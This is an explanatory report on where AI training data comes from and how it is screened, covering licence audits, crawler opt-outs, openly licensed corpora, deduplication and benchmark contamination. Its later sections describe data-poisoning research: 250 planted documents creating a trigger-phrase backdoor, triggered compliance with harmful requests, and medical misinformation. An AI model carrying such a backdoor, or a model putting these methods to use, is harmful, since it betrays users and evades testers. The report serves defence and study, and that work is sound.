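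Stanford and LAION both give what is now the standard advice, that builders check images against hash lists from child-protection organisations before training. Leading developers disclose too little about their data for outsiders to know how many follow it. Researchers have developed a way to test open image models for illegal capabilities without generating illegal images, as WebWire's *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content* reported in July 2026. Such a test could be useful when outsiders cannot inspect the training data.

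### Tracing 1,858 fine-tuning datasets

The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of legal and machine-learning specialists, investigated where fine-tuning data came from and on what terms. Its 2023 audit (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, *The Data Provenance Initiative*) covered 44 widely used collections containing 1,858 datasets. Developers often build such collections by repackaging older ones. The Flan Collection alone contains 450 datasets, and a single label on such a collection can hide many different licences.

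For each dataset, the auditors gathered every licence statement they could find in the paper, in the collection, and on GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code, three sites that host or list datasets. They then looked for a licence that the creators had given to the data rather than to the code published with it. They recorded whether it allowed commercial use, required attribution, or required adaptations to carry the same licence. If a dataset had several licences, they applied the strictest terms. Volunteers went through about 500 papers by hand to find the original sources of the text.

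The auditors then compared their results with the labels on the three sites:

| Site | No licence given | Label more permissive than the auditors' finding | Label in agreement with the auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 72% | 29% | 43% |
| Hugging Face | 69% | 27% | 35% |
| Papers with Code | 70% | 16% | 54% |

The columns overlap because a blank label also counts as too permissive if the auditors found a restrictive licence, and as agreement if they found no licence either. The paper's finding that 66% of Hugging Face's licences were in the wrong category also includes blanks, which account for about three quarters of the mismatches.

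The most worrying errors for a developer choosing data are among the datasets that look safe to use. Hugging Face listed 462 of the datasets as open to commercial use. The auditors agreed about 176 of them (38%), found no licence for 164 (35%), and found 122 (26%) restricted to non-commercial or academic use. They think uploaders often mistook the licence on a project's code for a licence on its data.

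Some of these classifications are open to dispute. OpenAI's terms forbid using its models' output to develop competing models, and the auditors treated datasets containing such output as non-commercial. They acknowledge that the terms may not bind someone who only downloads the output from a third party.

Even after this work, 31% of the datasets had no licence that the auditors could find, and 7% drew on web pages that the datasets' creators had not disclosed. The licences the auditors did find were the creators' own statements. If a university team copied the nurse's blog post into a medical question-answering dataset and released it under a permissive licence, the audit would confirm which licence the team chose, but not whether the nurse had given permission.

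The initiative's later audit of nearly 4,000 text, speech and video datasets suggests that this gap is large. Fewer than a third of the datasets had restrictive licences, but over 80% of the content they drew on carried non-commercial terms.

Dataset creators have become more likely to state a licence. In most years before 2022, between half and four fifths of new datasets had none, compared with 12% in 2023. But 61% of the 2023 datasets were restricted to non-commercial or academic use, up from an average of 20% in earlier years. Model-written data that carries OpenAI's terms probably explains part of the rise.

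### Websites' restrictions on AI crawlers

The initiative also audited what websites permit. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) reports that the audit covered 14,000 sites and concentrated on the domains behind widely used text corpora. In April 2023, almost none of these sites' robots.txt files restricted AI crawlers. A year later, according to *terms.txt* (2026), such restrictions covered more than 5% of the corpora's tokens and more than a quarter of the tokens from the most actively maintained domains. Terms of service restricted 45% of C4, a popular filtered version of Common Crawl, and often contradicted the same site's robots.txt file.

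*AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026), a November study of startups' websites, cites research that found an initial surge in restrictions on AI crawlers, then slower growth, and a small but increasing number of sites that invite the crawlers. Startups may want chatbots to mention them, while news publishers can license their text to AI companies. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) found that publishers including the Wall Street Journal, the Washington Post and Le Monde blocked popular AI crawlers but allowed those of OpenAI, which had licensing agreements with them.

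The same study found that 6.5% of websites blocked the crawler that fetches pages when a ChatGPT user asks for them, 6.1% blocked Anthropic's equivalent, and 4.0% blocked Google's search crawler. These figures are shares of websites, so they are not comparable with the earlier shares of tokens, and they don't cover the crawlers that collect training data.

Restrictions in robots.txt are a poor substitute for an agreement with a custodian. Site owners name the crawlers they want to exclude, so a site that blocks OpenAI's crawler but not Common Crawl's may still end up in a training corpus. Compliance also varies by type of crawler, and site owners cannot use the file to withdraw pages that a crawler has already copied.

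Deletion from Common Crawl's archive has also caused a dispute. In 2025 The Atlantic accused Common Crawl of lying to publishers about its activities. Common Crawl's executive director, Rich Skrenta, called such allegations "untrue", according to PPC Land's *Common Crawl defends archive practices amid deletion claims*. Common Crawl has published a list of every legal opt-out request it has received, which corpus builders can check their own copies against.

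Builders could make better use of these signals. Common Crawl archives the robots.txt files it fetches, so a builder could record the rules that applied when the crawler copied each page. Newer formats separate permission to crawl from permission to train. For example, the internet company Cloudflare has introduced a robots.txt line that lets websites state separate preferences for search, AI training and use as input to an AI system.

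### Checking sources before or after copying

Health platforms such as N3C approve each source before it sends any records. If they find mistakes later, they know who supplied the data and who received it. The audits of LAION-5B and the fine-tuning datasets began after developers had copied the data and trained models on it. Correcting a licence error on a website may take only a few minutes, but developers may have already spent millions training a model on the affected data.

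Some checks could have been done before release without a custodian for the web. LAION already had a partnership with the British child-protection organisation when the Stanford report appeared, and it could have sought the Canadian list before releasing the dataset. A hosting site could also ask an uploader whether a licence covers the data or only the code.

An auditor can trace a dataset's sources only if there are records to check or people to ask. Each of the 1,858 fine-tuning datasets had a name and a short list of parents, and usually a paper or a code repository with identifiable creators. If the paper was unclear, an auditor could write to them. The Olmo 3 pretraining mix drew on 3.15 billion web documents. Tracing them at one minute each would take about 52 million hours, or roughly 29,000 years of full-time work.

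AI agents could now do much of that reading, and checking domains instead of pages would reduce the work further. The August 2026 crawl covers 33.1 million registered domains. But many sites have no terms for an agent to read. A corpus builder could start with the domains that supply the most text, because an hour spent contacting one owner might settle the terms for millions of pages. For a blog with six posts and no contact address, the builder would have to decide whether to include text of unknown origin.

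## Text corpora built from openly licensed sources

The Common Pile, a collection of mostly English text, was designed to exclude text of unknown origin. It was limited to works in the public domain or under an open licence, which lets anyone use, change and share a work for any purpose. In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) describe collecting about eight terabytes from 30 sources and training language models on the result to see how the restriction affected the models' performance. *Common Corpus*, by Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2025), describes a multilingual collection with similar aims that holds about two trillion tokens in 517 million documents.

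### Finding text with a trustworthy licence

The Common Pile draws on scientific papers, patents, court decisions, parliamentary debates, Wikipedia, question-and-answer forums, old books and code. Some of this material is in the public domain, including US government documents and books published in the United States before 1929. For the rest, the team accepted licences such as CC BY, which mainly requires attribution, and the MIT licence for software. It rejected licences that forbid commercial use or adaptation.

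Someone can repost a newspaper article and label it CC BY without holding the copyright, a practice known as "license laundering". Kandpal and colleagues therefore used only sources where they were confident that the copyright holder had supplied the licence. They rejected OpenAlex, a large catalogue of research papers, for this reason. Because false notices are common on YouTube, they hand-picked more than 2,000 channels that publish original material. They also downloaded about 330,000 wikis that volunteers had archived, then removed those that seemed to contain a lot of copied work, such as collections of song lyrics.

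Ordinary web pages were harder. The team searched 52 Common Crawl releases for pages with a Creative Commons notice. Such a notice may cover only one photograph on the page, so the team checked the 1,000 domains with the most text by hand and kept the 537 that applied the licence to all their text. Software also misses many licensed pages because their owners show the licence as an image badge.

This method favours big sites because it draws only from the top 1,000 domains. It would leave out a nurse's six-post blog even if every page carried a CC BY notice.

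Langlais and colleagues were less strict. OpenAlex supplied 192 billion of the 281 billion tokens in their science collection, and they included transcripts of two million YouTube videos that uploaders had labelled CC BY. More than half of their corpus is in the public domain, much of it old books and newspapers. For most authors, they accepted works only if the author had been dead for at least 70 years. For American authors, they accepted works published at least 95 years earlier. If they could not identify the author, they accepted only works from before 1884.

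### Extracting the text

Each source needs its own extraction method. PubMed Central, a US archive of medical papers, provides structured files that convert easily to text. The more than 470,000 hours of YouTube video required speech-recognition software. Old books come as scans, and the software that converts them to text makes mistakes such as "tho" for "the".

The Common Pile's builders dropped scanned documents whose words were too unlikely in ordinary English. The Common Corpus team instead trained a language model to repair scanning errors. Langlais and colleagues acknowledge that this model can rewrite the text on badly damaged pages. The record would still list a newspaper from 1793 as the source, even though the model had written some of the words. Keeping the uncorrected scan beside the repaired text, as OMOP keeps a hospital's original value, would let readers check what the model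 changed.

### Filtering by language and quality

The Common Pile's builders used software to estimate each document's language and generally kept those that scored above 0.5 for English. They also scored web pages with a quality classifier, a program trained on examples of good and bad text.

Suppose a simple classifier adds up the weights assigned to certain words on a page: 1.2 for "measure", 0.4 for "hours", −1.5 for "cheap" and −2.0 for "click". A page explaining that laboratories measure fasting glucose after eight hours without food totals 1.6, and a page telling readers to click for a cheap glucose meter totals −3.5. The formula 1/(1 + e^−x), where x is the total, turns these into scores of 0.83 and 0.03.

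A threshold of 0.5 would keep only the first page. The Common Pile used 0.0001, which would keep both and remove only pages with a total below about −9.2. Such a low threshold makes sense for a team that had already checked the sites by hand. Builders of general web corpora often remove much more. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), a report on a family of open models from Swiss public institutions, describes a multilingual corpus that keeps only the top-scoring 10% of documents in each language.

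This kind of classifier does not measure accuracy at any threshold. The first page would get the same score if it gave the upper limit for normal fasting glucose as 56 mmol/L instead of 5.6.

### Removing personal data and near-duplicates

The Common Pile's builders replaced email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses in most of their sources, but not in the old books. The Common Corpus team reported that the tool it used for this kind of filtering caught 55–60% of texts containing phone numbers with its standard settings. Adding patterns for more number formats raised this to 85%, which is unimpressive for one of the easier identifiers to find. The team replaced the details it found with realistic fictional ones.

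Kandpal and colleagues treated two documents as near-duplicates if they shared more than 90% of their overlapping 20-word sequences. A page of 1,019 words contains 1,000 such sequences. Changing one word in the middle alters the 20 sequences that include it, so the copies still share 98% and the filter removes one. Changing five widely spaced words alters 100 sequences, so the copies share exactly 90% and the filter keeps both. Shorter texts need fewer changes to avoid removal. Changing one word in the middle of a 119-word notice reduces the overlap to 80%.

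The software goes through the collection once and records the sequences it has seen in a Bloom filter, because comparing every pair of documents would take far too long. A Bloom filter is a compact table that can show whether a sequence has probably appeared before. It doesn't store where the sequence appeared, so a builder who wants every address for a text has to record them separately.

Filtering and deduplication reduced the Common Pile from 693 million documents to 234 million, and from 7.6 to 1.8 terabytes. Computer code accounted for about four fifths of the reduction in size.

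### Recording where each document came from

Every document in Common Corpus has fields for an identifier, collection, licence, date, title, creator and language, though some fields may be empty. The identifier often links to the original. Kandpal and colleagues object that the corpus does not retain full licence information for each document across all its sources.

The entries that do exist are not fully harmonised. About 288 billion tokens are labelled "CC-By" with no version number, 2.1 billion "CC-BY-4.0", and 10.4 billion only "Open license". A conformance check would flag the vague labels in minutes.

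Smaller projects can do better. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) presents a corpus of Polish texts from before 1918, with a table listing each document's provider, year, place, type and the basis of its rights. The builders also published estimates of how badly scanning had corrupted each document. But that corpus has only 3.1 billion words, and the Common Pile's builders still admit to gaps after much more work. They collected their data in late 2024, and owners may have changed their licences since. A public-domain government report may also quote a book still in copyright, which a licence field for the whole document cannot show.

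### How well the models performed

Kandpal and colleagues compared datasets by training identical 1.7-billion-parameter models on 28 billion tokens from each, then giving the models seven tests of knowledge and common sense. The model trained on the filtered Common Pile averaged 40.8%, compared with 43.7% for FineWeb, a leading web corpus not filtered by licence, and 37.6% for Common Corpus.

The comparison somewhat favours the Common Pile, because its builders chose how much of each source to include based partly on results from the same tests. The tests were also in English, while only about half of Common Corpus's tokens are in English. The gap between the two open corpora is therefore weak evidence about which has the better English text.

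The team then trained Comma v0.1-1T, a 7-billion-parameter model, on one trillion tokens and compared it with models of the same size trained on a similar amount of less restricted text. The first two columns below are averages calculated from the published results.

| Model | Nine knowledge and reasoning tests | Two coding tests | All eleven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comma v0.1-1T | 58.9 | 36.0 | 54.7 |
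| OpenLLaMA | 59.8 | 30.8 | 54.5 |
| MPT | 59.7 | 30.3 | 54.3 |
| StableLM | 59.9 | 27.6 | 54.0 |
| LLaMA | 59.9 | 23.9 | 53.4 |
| RPJ-INCITE | 56.4 | 13.5 | 48.6 |
| Qwen3 8B (36 trillion tokens) | 69.1 | 81.0 | 71.3 |

Comma has the best overall average among models with similar training budgets, but only because of the coding tests. On the other nine tests, it is about one point behind four of its five rivals. That is still a good result for a model whose builders excluded most of the web from its training data. A second version, trained on two trillion tokens, averaged 57.4, between Llama 2 at 55.8 and DeepSeekLLM at 58.8.

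The averages don't show how much Comma's results varied by benchmark. It did well on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, scoring 42.4% against LLaMA's 34.8%. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene, it scored 62.6%, while its rivals scored 70% to 78%. Kandpal and colleagues cite research linking HellaSwag scores to personal blogs, tutorials, and text about hobbies and sports, all of which are scarce in the Common Pile.

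### The distance from frontier models

After filtering, the Common Pile contains roughly 460 billion tokens of distinct text. To reach one trillion tokens, the team repeated many sources six times. For two trillion, it repeated the whole mixture, so some sources appeared up to 16 times in training. According to Langlais and colleagues, the 2025 models with published figures trained on 14 to 36 trillion tokens.

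Qwen3 8B, in the last row of the table, is about the same size as Comma but was trained on 36 times as much text, and it scored far higher. Its builders also had later methods, so the gap is not due to data alone. Today's frontier models are much larger than either. The Comma experiments therefore show that openly licensed text could produce small models like those of 2023 and 2024, but they are weak evidence about whether it could produce a frontier model. The supply is growing, though, as about half of the Common Pile dates from 2020 or later.

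The shortage of openly licensed text is worse outside English. Common Corpus has at least 10 billion tokens in each of nine languages, but its selection reflects what European and American libraries have digitised. The corpus holds 36 billion tokens of Latin, 2.2 billion of Chinese and less than half a billion of Hindi.

National projects are filling some of these gaps. Gienapp, Schlatt and colleagues (2025) report 154.56 billion tokens from 41 sources with verifiable licences in *The German Commons*. In *GPT-NL Public Corpus*, van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues (2026) add 36 billion Dutch tokens that no other pretraining corpus contains. They also reused parts of larger corpora, including Common Corpus, after further checks.

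### Honouring later opt-outs

Unlike the Common Pile, the Apertus corpus includes general web text unless the site's owner has opted out. Most corpora that respect robots.txt apply only the rules in force when the crawler visited, but Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) describe in *Apertus* how they also applied later opt-outs to pages crawled earlier.

The team ranked domains by how much text they had contributed and took the top million for English and the top million for other languages. In January 2025 it fetched the current robots.txt file from every site it could still reach. If a file blocked AI crawlers, the team removed the blocked pages from all its crawls from 2013 to 2024. This removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of those in other languages, much less than the Common Pile's rule removes. But sites outside these lists, or with no robots.txt file, were kept by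 default, and many owners may not know that such a file exists.

The method works only if the corpus still has each page's address. For the version released in October 2026, which also handles images and audio, Xu and colleagues preferred sources that had kept the original addresses. Some image datasets recorded only the hosting service or the name of another dataset, and the team noted that it could not apply opt-outs to them, which at least makes the gap visible.

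For MINT-1T, a dataset of web pages with images, the team found that excluding domains that had opted out would remove roughly 2% of the data, while keeping only domains whose robots.txt files were in its database would remove roughly 96%. The team had therefore not checked the preferences of the sites that supplied most of the dataset.

Opt-outs also have limited effect on a trained model. The October version continued training from the 2025 models. If a site opted out between the two releases, the team could exclude its pages from the new data, but the starting model had already learned from them.

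### Tracing an output to training text

Ai2, the American institute that makes the Olmo models, promised "full traceability back to training data" when it announced Olmo 3 in 2025. The simplest way to trace a model's answer is to build a searchable index of the corpus and look up word sequences from the answer. If a model gives a wrong glucose range in an unusual phrase, an outsider can search for the phrase, find the page it appears on and see which source the page came from.

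An exact match shows that the text was in the training data, but not that it caused the answer. Common phrases match thousands of pages, and an answer with new wording may match none. Kandpal and colleagues point out that attributing a model's output to the data that influenced it is still an open research problem.

Published data also allows experiments that anyone can repeat. The Apertus team inserted passages from old books into its training data, some once and others up to 128 times, and released the passages. To discourage memorisation, the training method left about 2% of tokens out of the loss, so the model was never trained to predict any passage in full. Hernández-Cano and colleagues report that this suppressed word-for-word recall even of passages repeated 128 times.

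On 30 November 2026 Ai2 announced a new series of fully open releases. The first is Olmicro, a set of five small models with their training data, code and 1,707 intermediate versions, according to oaoage's *Ai2 の Olmicro* (2026). A researcher could use those versions to look for when in training a model began to reproduce a passage. Releases this complete are still unusual. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none supplied the data recipe that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

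### Permission without a custodian

The Common Pile's builders carried out two of the health platforms' steps, admitting sources and describing them, without anyone in the role of N3C's hospitals. This reduced their coverage. They kept about 15 billion tokens from 52 Common Crawl releases, while Olmo 3's training mix has some 4.4 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, counting repeated pages, or about 300 times as many.

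In return, they can work with 30 named sources instead of billions of pages of uncertain origin. For example, to test whether a set of question-and-answer datasets had given their small model an unfair advantage, they retrained the model without that source. Its average score fell from 40.8% to 40.0%. A developer could remove a source containing planted documents in the same way, but would have to retrain the model.

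An open licence is a much weaker arrangement than N3C's agreements with hospitals. The licensor permits use of the text but does not promise accuracy, answers to questions or corrections. Anyone can edit Wikipedia or post code on GitHub, so an attacker could plant a document under a valid licence. Open licensing also does not screen out hazardous text. Research papers make up over a quarter of the Comma training mix, and medicine and biology are the largest fields among them, so the mix may well contain a higher share of technical biology than ordinary web text does.

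Open licences also reduce the control of organisations that might otherwise act as custodians. In July 2024 Stack Exchange, which runs question-and-answer sites, stopped publishing copies of its data on the Internet Archive. Its replacement export tool left out many questions. The Common Pile combined the last official copies with ones that volunteers had uploaded, as the licence allowed. Stack Exchange had less control over its data than a hospital would have had if it stopped sending records to N3C.

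However, a source with a real custodian can be harder for outsiders to inspect. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports that outsiders can rebuild about 99% of the model's training mix, everything except Genios, a commercially licensed corpus. Because the developers had to negotiate for Genios, they presumably know whom to ask about an error, but they can publish only summary figures for it.

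A developer can apply different rules to different parts of a corpus. It could label each document as openly licensed, obtained under contract, checked for opt-outs or unchecked, and publish the share of the corpus in each group. It could then use unchecked text only for material that is scarce in the other groups, such as everyday writing or Hindi, and test how the model performs without it.

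## Leaked test questions, planted documents and hazardous text

Builders can reduce the number of leaked test questions, planted documents and hazardous texts in a corpus by screening the text, or by recording where it comes from and admitting only some sources. Licence records alone do not keep this material out. Screening works best for hazardous text, because the words themselves are dangerous. Checking sources matters more for planted documents, because an attacker can make them look ordinary. Builders need both methods for leaked test questions.

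### Matching word sequences

Developers usually look for leaked questions by searching their training data for runs of words that also appear in a benchmark. For GPT-3, OpenAI looked for shared runs of 13 words.

An invented test question reads, "A nurse measures a fasting blood glucose of 180 milligrams per decilitre. What is this value in millimoles per litre?" It has 20 words and therefore eight overlapping runs of 13 words. A web page that copies the question shares all eight, so the filter removes it. The filter would miss a blog post that asks readers to "convert a fasting glucose reading of 180 mg/dL to mmol/L". The answer is still 10, but the post never shares more than two words in a row with the question. A filter that matched two-word runs would catch the post, but it would also delete nearly every page in English.

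Matching can also remove harmless text. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023) gives the example of two different multiple-choice questions with the same answer options. In the same study, models trained on rephrased test questions reached GPT-4's scores on three popular benchmarks.

### How many reworded questions get through

Olmo 3's training data is public, so outsiders can count the paraphrases that remain in it. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched all of the model's fine-tuning data and a random 1% of its pretraining data. They used embeddings to find the texts closest to each test question. A language model then judged whether learning to solve the training example would be enough to solve the test question.

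They found at least one such duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems they took from CodeForces, a programming competition site. They then tried the removal methods that several developers have published. The best method caught 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.3% of the MBPP ones, and all the methods together caught 10.9% and 0.6%, respectively. These rates are low partly because Olmo 3's makers had already removed the easy matches.

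The figure for MBPP is less serious than it looks. One of the benchmark's problems asks for a function that flattens a nested list, a standard exercise that programmers were posting long before the benchmark existed. We can't tell from the text alone whether someone copied the test or set the same exercise, but we often could from a record of the page's date and address. That distinction matters for deciding whether anyone made a mistake, but less for interpreting the score, since the model has practised the problem either way.

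The search also found word-for-word copies. At least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles on which Olmo 3's developers had reported results, was in their reinforcement learning data. They have since fixed the error. Developers who keep their data private may have made similar mistakes that outsiders can't find.

### How far leakage raises scores

*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) measured the effect of deliberate leakage. The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies each of six benchmarks. The resulting model averaged 53.3% on those benchmarks, compared with 42.5% for the same model fine-tuned on 15,000 clean examples. A third version, fine-tuned on 1.2 million clean examples, averaged 61.2%, so leakage took far less training but raised scores less.

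Spiesberger and colleagues tested whether training a model on rewordings of some benchmark questions improves its score on the others. They took 250 questions from MuSR, a test of reasoning about long stories, wrote four rewordings of each of 125 questions, and put these 500 items into a set of 10,000 fine-tuning examples. After ten passes through the data, three models scored 10 to 11 percentage points higher on the remaining 125 questions than models fine-tuned on clean data.

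The researchers call this contamination rate realistic because they estimated that about four in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given MBPP problem. But that estimate comes from common programming exercises, and they found no natural duplicates of MuSR in the data they searched. For Olmo 3, part of the gap also arose because the clean model got worse in the later passes. The result is good evidence that a benchmark score can rise without any of the scored questions leaking, but 10 points probably overestimates the gain for benchmarks with unusual questions.

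*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) found direct evidence of leakage in recent base models, which are models that have finished pretraining but not fine-tuning. The researchers showed each of four models a few solved questions and one new one, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models wrote out further questions from the same test, in order and with the correct answers. The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced all of it, including the reference answer.

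They then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, marking every leaked question as wrong:

| Base model | Share of HumanEval leaked | Average score | Average with leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 77.95 | 76.48 |
| Hy3-preview (Tencent) | 6.7% | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 (Xiaomi) | 73.8% | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash (Baidu) | 96.3% | 85.17 | 68.55 |

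ERNIE falls from first place to last. That doesn't prove it is the weakest of the four, since it could presumably have solved some of the leaked questions without having seen them. Its adjusted score on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, is 3.66%, which is surely far below its real ability.

The matching rule can miss leaks too. HumanEval+ uses the same problems as HumanEval, with more thorough tests and revised reference solutions, but by this rule only 6.1% of it leaked into ERNIE. The rule would also miss a leak if the model had learned a paraphrase of a question, or had seen the question but did not recite it.

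ERNIE reproduced four consecutive HumanEval problems, including the original's misspelling of "example". This suggests that it learned from a copy of the test file rather than from scattered discussions of the problems. The study can't show whether anyone included the file on purpose. Either screening or a list of source files should have caught an accidental inclusion, but neither would help with a deliberate one unless someone outside the company could inspect the records.

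### Marker strings and held-back tests

*Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes how benchmark makers can add a unique string of characters to their files to make them easier to recognise. Corpus builders can then drop any page that contains the string. If they don't, a model that can complete the string was probably trained on the benchmark. The string is a simple form of provenance because it stays with the text. It fails when someone copies or rewords a question without including the string, and filtering depends on corpus builders choosing to search for it.

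Another method allows several equally good answers to each question and picks one at random as the official answer. If each question has two good answers, a model that was not trained on the official answers should match them about half the time. A score of 90% would be evidence of a leak.

Some test makers withhold the questions or the grading rules. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* examines how well this worked for Terminal-Bench 4.0, which gives AI agents computer tasks and grades them with tests that the agents do not see. One task asks for a four-part harmonisation in the style of a Bach chorale. When prompted to list the task's instructions, Kimi K3.1 Pro, a recent Chinese model, included the four vocal ranges that the hidden test checks, although the task had not mentioned them.

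One example is weak evidence, because a model could infer conventional vocal ranges from general knowledge of music. But K3.1 Pro's output included possible hidden rules in 9 of 63 tasks during normal solving, compared with 1 of 63 for the earlier Kimi K3. An audit by Schaeffer and Räuker had also found that K3.1's answers still followed a hidden rule after a task was edited to contradict it, which is hard to explain by guessing.

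People who assemble training data can still get a test file that is hidden from the model while it works. When evaluators run even a fully private test on a company's servers, the company receives the questions. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend continually refreshing tests, which is safer but makes scores from different months harder to compare.

### Planted documents

An attacker may plant documents in training data to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger phrase. Ordinary testing can miss it because testers don't know the phrase. Researchers used to assume that the attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the corpus, which would make larger corpora safer.

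*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and added 100, 250 or 500 planted documents to each model's training data. The documents were meant to make the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise.

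The attack worked at every model size with 250 planted documents, but not with 100. The 13-billion-parameter models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest ones, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training tokens, but this did not weaken the attack.

The researchers also planted examples in fine-tuning data that taught a model to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. The number of planted examples again mattered much more than their share of the data. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

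A model that writes gibberish is more a nuisance than a danger, and a more complicated behaviour might take more documents. Frontier models are also much larger than 13 billion parameters. Still, if the number of documents needed stays roughly constant, larger web corpora give an attacker more places to hide the documents.

Planted text can also do harm without a trigger. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues replaced one in every 100,000 training tokens with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to repeat medical errors but did as well as clean models on the standard medical benchmarks. The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* gives the increase in harmful answers as 4.8%.

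The poisoned share of the training data may matter more for false medical claims than for a backdoor. Other documents in the corpus can contradict false claims about a vaccine, but no clean document contradicts a made-up trigger phrase. Rarely discussed medicines could therefore be easier targets than common ones.

Medical misinformation is hard to screen out because a false article can be fluent and well organised, and quality classifiers give such writing high scores. Alber and colleagues instead checked the models' answers against a knowledge graph, a database of accepted relationships between diseases, drugs and treatments. The check caught 91.9% of harmful passages, and according to the review, 81.3% of the passages it flagged were harmful. Like the plausibility limits that physicians set for hospital laboratory values, the graph works because experts have already agreed on what is normal.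 Few subjects outside medicine have anything comparable, and the check would flag a true discovery as wrong until someone updated the graph.

### The odds of finding a planted document

As with the illegal links in LAION-5B, random audits are a poor way to look for a few hundred planted documents. Suppose an attacker has planted 250 among a billion, and auditors read 10,000 documents chosen at random. Each one has a 250 in 1,000,000,000 chance of being planted, so the chance of meeting at least one is

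1 − (1 − 0.00000025)^10,000 ≈ 0.0025, or about 0.25%.

The auditors would have to read about 12 million documents to have a 95% chance of coming across a planted one. Language models could read that many, or even the whole corpus, but any reader also has to recognise a planted document. That is easy if the document is gibberish, but hard if it is a plausible article with one false claim about a drug.

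Random audits are still useful for measuring common problems. A fault that affects 1% of documents would appear about 100 times in a sample of 10,000.

### Admitting sources

Controlling which sources enter the corpus makes it harder to plant documents there. Anyone can put up 250 pages on the open web, but if a corpus takes medical text only from journals and official bodies, an attacker has to get past an editor repeatedly and may leave a name or an account behind.

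The supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* applies this idea to The Pile, an older public corpus with 22 components. The researchers called 15 of them "stable", meaning someone moderates what goes in. These include PubMed's medical papers, court opinions, patents and books published before 1919. They called the other seven, including Common Crawl, GitHub and YouTube subtitles, "vulnerable" because users can upload what they like. PubMed's two collections supplied most of the medical terms in the corpus, but Common Crawl's share was significant.

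Some of these labels overstate how safe the sources are. The researchers count Wikipedia as stable because its editors are vigilant, but they acknowledge that vandalism of an obscure article may go unnoticed. An attacker could also time an edit so that a crawler copies the page before anyone reverts it. Books published before 1919 are safe from today's attackers, but some contain medical advice that would now be dangerous. Peer reviewers sometimes approve fraudulent papers.

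A small breach of a trusted source can be enough. A source that supplies 0.1% of a billion documents supplies a million, and if every one were an attempt to corrupt it, editors who rejected 99.975% of them would still let 250 through. In practice they face far fewer attempts, but one careless editor or stolen account could let in 250 documents without anyone noticing a change in the source's quality.

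Admission control also excludes a great deal of text, as the Common Pile's builders found when they restricted their corpus to open licences. It is more practical for fine-tuning data, where a developer might have a few dozen suppliers and can sign a contract with each. Souly and colleagues point out that developers often get this data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate. A contract would not prevent infiltration, but a developer that recorded which contractor wrote each example could remove one contractor's work and retrain.

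### Filtering hazardous text

Hazardous text can have excellent provenance, for example in a respected journal, so screening has to do most of the work.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether filtering training data could keep a model from learning about biological threats. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each, with and without filtering. To build the filters, they used a language model to extract key terms from 24,453 scientific papers on relevant topics. The strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two of these terms, which was 8.4% of documents in pretraining and 9.4% in a shorter final phase. A milder version, used in the final phase, passed the flagged documents to a trained classifier and removed only those classified as hazardous, which reduced the share of documents removed in that phase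 to 5.0%.

The researchers measured the effect with questions about knowledge that experts consider a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They had to clean the test first, because a model could score 46% on the four-option questions just by choosing the longest answer. When the models had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, the filtered models did no better than chance. The filtered models showed no apparent loss on tests of general knowledge and common sense outside biology.

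The filtered models also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge through further training on hazardous material. They withstood up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens, whereas existing safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps. This matters most for models with published parameters, because the developer cannot stop anyone from training them further. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes filtering as one of the most durable defences available for such models.

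But a filtered model can still use information in a passage it is given. The filtered models did well on 1,000 biology questions when the researchers gave them passages containing the answers. Another safeguard, which disrupts a model's internal processing of hazardous text, helped prevent this. No combination of defences worked when the researchers both trained the model further and gave it the passages.

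O'Brien and colleagues note that someone who can find the right passage could read it without the model. That is less reassuring now that AI agents can search, compare and summarise many papers. Filtering therefore protects best where the hazardous information is hard to find, and it also needs restrictions on access to the most sensitive biological data. A filtered model's ability to use text it is given could be useful if the model stays on its developer's servers. The developer could connect it to a database of sensitive research only for approved users, much as a trusted research environment gives only approved researchers access to health records.

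### Newer filtering experiments

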